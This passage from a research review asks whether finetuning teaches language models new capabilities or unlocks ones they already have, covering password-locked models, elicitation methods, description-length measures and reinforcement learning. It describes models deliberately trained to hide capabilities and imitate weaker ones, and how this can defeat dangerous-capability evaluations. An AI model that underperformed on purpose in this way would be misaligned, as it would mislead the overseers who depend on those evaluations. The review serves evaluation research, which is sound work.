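| Transfer to new tasks | The improvement extends beyond the training tasks | General signs of difficulty also transfer | The ranking of answers transferred better than the scale |
| Arbitrary labels | The model can report the signal in any code | It attaches the code to surface cues | First names worked as well as ordered words |
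| Different starting model | A model predicts its own errors better than another model can | The other model is simply weaker | The advantage was about 0.01 AUROC, if it exists |
| Untrained starting model | The same finetuning fails from random weights | Pretraining supplied only general skills that finetuning built on | No direct test, though surface features predicted some errors |
| Causal intervention | Changing a signal from the base model changes the trained model's reports | Finetuning found a new use for an old feature | It worked, but mostly in post-trained models |

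Passing a second test adds the most evidence when the alternative explanation for passing it differs from the one for passing the first. A model that had memorised success rates could pass both the few-shot test and the test of how many examples it needs, so passing both is only slightly better evidence than passing one.

### Capabilities that experimenters hid

The tests are easier to judge on a model that is known to have the capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then finetuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance this recovered.

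On programming and competition mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the capability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, recovering it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program or worked solution gives the model more information than a single answer letter and is harder to memorise.

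Needing hundreds of examples is therefore weak evidence that finetuning taught the capability. A confidence label is also very short, often just "right" or "wrong", so the thousand graded examples in the table could have merely unlocked it.

The transfer test worked well in mathematics. Finetuning on one area restored performance in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent.

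Finetuning may hide a capability only superficially, which would make it unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch to hide a capability, using a task that applies simple functions in sequence. These networks needed two to four times as many examples to recover the capability as networks locked by finetuning, but still only a small number. Capabilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to recover, because the experiment explicitly trained the models to perform well with the password.

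*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more ways of recovering hidden capabilities. According to its summary, finetuning worked best, few-shot prompts worked fairly well, and steering the activations did not work. Hofstätter and colleagues also hid capabilities with a second method, circuit-breaking. On programming problems, they could then recover the capability only by finetuning or by training the model not to refuse. Since a few-shot prompt or an intervention on the activations can fail even when the capability is there, a negative result on either test is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

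These studies show how often the tests miss a capability that exists. To measure how often the tests misclassify a learned capability as unlocked, researchers need a model that lacks the capability at the start.

### A scale instead of two categories

"Learned" and "unlocked" are better understood as the ends of a scale. Finetuning always supplies some information, if only about which of its existing skills a model should use, and it always relies on features from pretraining. A model's place on the scale depends on how much finetuning must supply to reach a given score, which researchers can measure in examples, trainable weights or bits.

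*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Even a small LoRA correction usually trains more weights than that, so a successful LoRA run is weak evidence of how much the base model was missing.

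Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and let $L$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L).$$

Suppose we finetune a model to judge whether answers are right. At first it assigns a probability of 50% every time, for a loss of one bit per label, and by the end its loss is 0.7 bits. If the loss falls steadily over the first 20 examples, the average excess over the final loss is 0.15 bits and the total is 3 bits. If the same fall takes 2,000 examples, the total is 300 bits, so the model needed 100 times as much information to reach the same final loss.

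Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows if the model already has the capability. If finetuning has to teach the capability, EDL per example should rise for a while, because the model has to see several parts of the task before it can generalise. If the labels are random, EDL should be about zero, so shuffled labels are a useful control.

They also tested a capability that was absent at the start. After they taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a related task required 10 to 100 times less information and looked like elicitation, whereas before it had looked like teaching. *Bits That Count* likewise finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

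EDL has limits as a test of the elicitation hypothesis. It depends on the training method, and the model may mostly learn the output format from the early examples, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also doesn't measure how the model makes its predictions. A base model that had learned which questions people find hard might need as few bits as one that could detect its own uncertainty.

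### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar claim about assistants: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 with LIMA, a model that learned to follow instructions well from only 1,000 examples.

Critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first thousand examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the hypothesis needs a target score. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score using that model:

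$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or new weights, so the definition lets us compare few-shot prompting and finetuning on the same scale. The hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. One of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. By the same measure, the single temperature that corrects much of an assistant's miscalibration on multiple-choice questions takes a few dozen bits to specify, not counting the code that applies it.

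The researchers also ran the test with an untrained starting model. For Olmo3 7B, the best score they could reach on GSM8K was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from pretrained ones. On a test of following checkable instructions, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. Some of the instruction-following score evidently doesn't require pretraining, so an untrained model provides a baseline that the finetuned score should far exceed.

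Specifying a target score answers the critics, but it also limits the hypothesis to that score, because the same skill can look unlocked at a modest score and learned at a higher one. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the programs reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist that nobody has found.

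After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. They acknowledge that the post-training data included the training sets for both tasks, which could explain part of the effect.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers makes models much better at mathematics and programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

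$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising its success rate to 60% would help users a lot but barely change pass@256.

The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K questions that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

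*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this view for short training runs. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But the paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under the more lenient of two scoring rules.

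The most direct reply is from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't expand what the model solves, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which makes it fail at other problems it could solve before.

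Chen and colleagues followed the problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their final method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, or by three of the 30 problems, but changed it by no more than 0.4 points on three larger benchmarks.

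Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would have a 77% chance of failing all 256 times. In one of the hidden-capability experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model so that it produced random tokens without the password. Reinforcement learning could not recover the capability because the model never produced a good answer to reinforce. Sampling from that model without the password would have suggested that the capability was absent, even though the password would have restored it. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can do when sampled from a given prompt, which may be less than what its weights contain.

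Other replies suggest that the answer depends on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to pretraining checkpoints. When applied after supervised finetuning on solutions to the same questions, it raised only pass@1. However, pass@32 may not capture everything a model can do, because the base models that Yue and colleagues tested sometimes needed more than 32 attempts to match their RL-trained versions.

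*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. It finds that a small linear change to the base model often approximates the trained model well, and that the internal features change little. Longer training on unfamiliar tasks can move the model further from the base model and let it solve more problems.

Studies of the activations also point to a mixture of learning and unlocking. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes the output distribution but not how a model represents errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies a stable core of features that training only strengthened, and 13 others that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but had one by the end. Those 13 may be new, or the model may have begun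 using existing features for reasoning.

Short training on problems that the base model sometimes solves seems mainly to unlock existing ability, but longer training on problems it almost never solves can add some new ability. Yue and Chen tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their experiments don't establish a limit for the much larger training runs at leading AI companies.

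### Sampling from a requested distribution

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that a model's outputs follow a distribution the user requests. If a user repeatedly asks for random numbers from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, each number should appear with the right frequency. The model needs no information about whether its answers are correct, so the study doesn't test the elicitation hypothesis about confidence. It does raise the same question about what finetuning adds.

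The researchers trained LoRA corrections for 12 models on 1,988 prompts covering 24 families of distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. One version used the correct probability of each possible next token as the training target, and the other used a number drawn from the distribution. Both reduced the typical error on new families by a factor of two to four.

The transfer test gives the best evidence that the models used existing knowledge. One of the new distributions had four peaks at positions stated in the prompt, although no training distribution had more than one peak inside its range. Training on numbers also made answers to requests such as "tell me a random city" more varied. When Qwen3 14B answered each such request 100 times, the first method raised the share of distinct answers from 10.9% to 49.1%. GPT-OSS 20B also gave more varied answers on a benchmark of open-ended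 requests, but its usefulness score fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

The number of examples is less informative, because a target in the first method could describe the probabilities of up to 1,001 different numbers, rather than just whether an answer was right or wrong. The model could therefore learn a great deal from fewer than 2,000 prompts.

Prompting models to generate a random string and reason from it helped some of them, but less reliably than finetuning did. No single sampling temperature gave the original models both valid numbers and the right distribution. Finetuning therefore did more than reverse a uniform sharpening of the models' probabilities, though it could have reversed a more complicated distortion caused by post-training.

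That possibility is hard to exclude because the starting models had already been through post-training, which often makes answers less varied. Baldelli and colleagues call these models "Base" to mean the checkpoints before their own finetuning. Repeating the experiment on the underlying pretrained models would show how much variety post-training had removed. A causal test could then show whether the finetuned models rely on features from pretraining, but the researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

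The most likely explanation is that the capability was partly learned and partly unlocked. The models probably learned what a Poisson distribution looks like during pretraining, and finetuning taught them to turn that knowledge into token probabilities. "Trainable" is an accurate word for this because it doesn't imply that the whole capability was new. The training also caused GSM8K scores to fall substantially overall.

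### Measuring what a model can do

A score from prompting alone is a lower bound on a model's ability, because a better prompt or a little finetuning may reveal more. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. Finetuning examples can also supply the capability, so a high score after finetuning may partly reflect what the model learned from them.

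An evaluator can limit this problem by reporting scores for several training set sizes, such as 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and by testing on subjects the examples don't cover. Giving the same training to a model known to lack the capability shows how much a model can learn from the examples. Training on shuffled labels shows how much of the improvement comes from learning the format.

The score after finetuning isn't an upper bound on a model's ability either. When Greenblatt and colleagues finetuned locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below their own hidden ability. They point out that this weakens dangerous-capability evaluations such as Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If a model is better at a task than anyone who can demonstrate it,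 evaluators may have to use reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

For safety decisions, how much finetuning a capability takes can matter more than whether finetuning taught or unlocked it. If 100 examples are enough to make a model useful for a cyberattack, anyone who can finetune the model can get that help with little effort.
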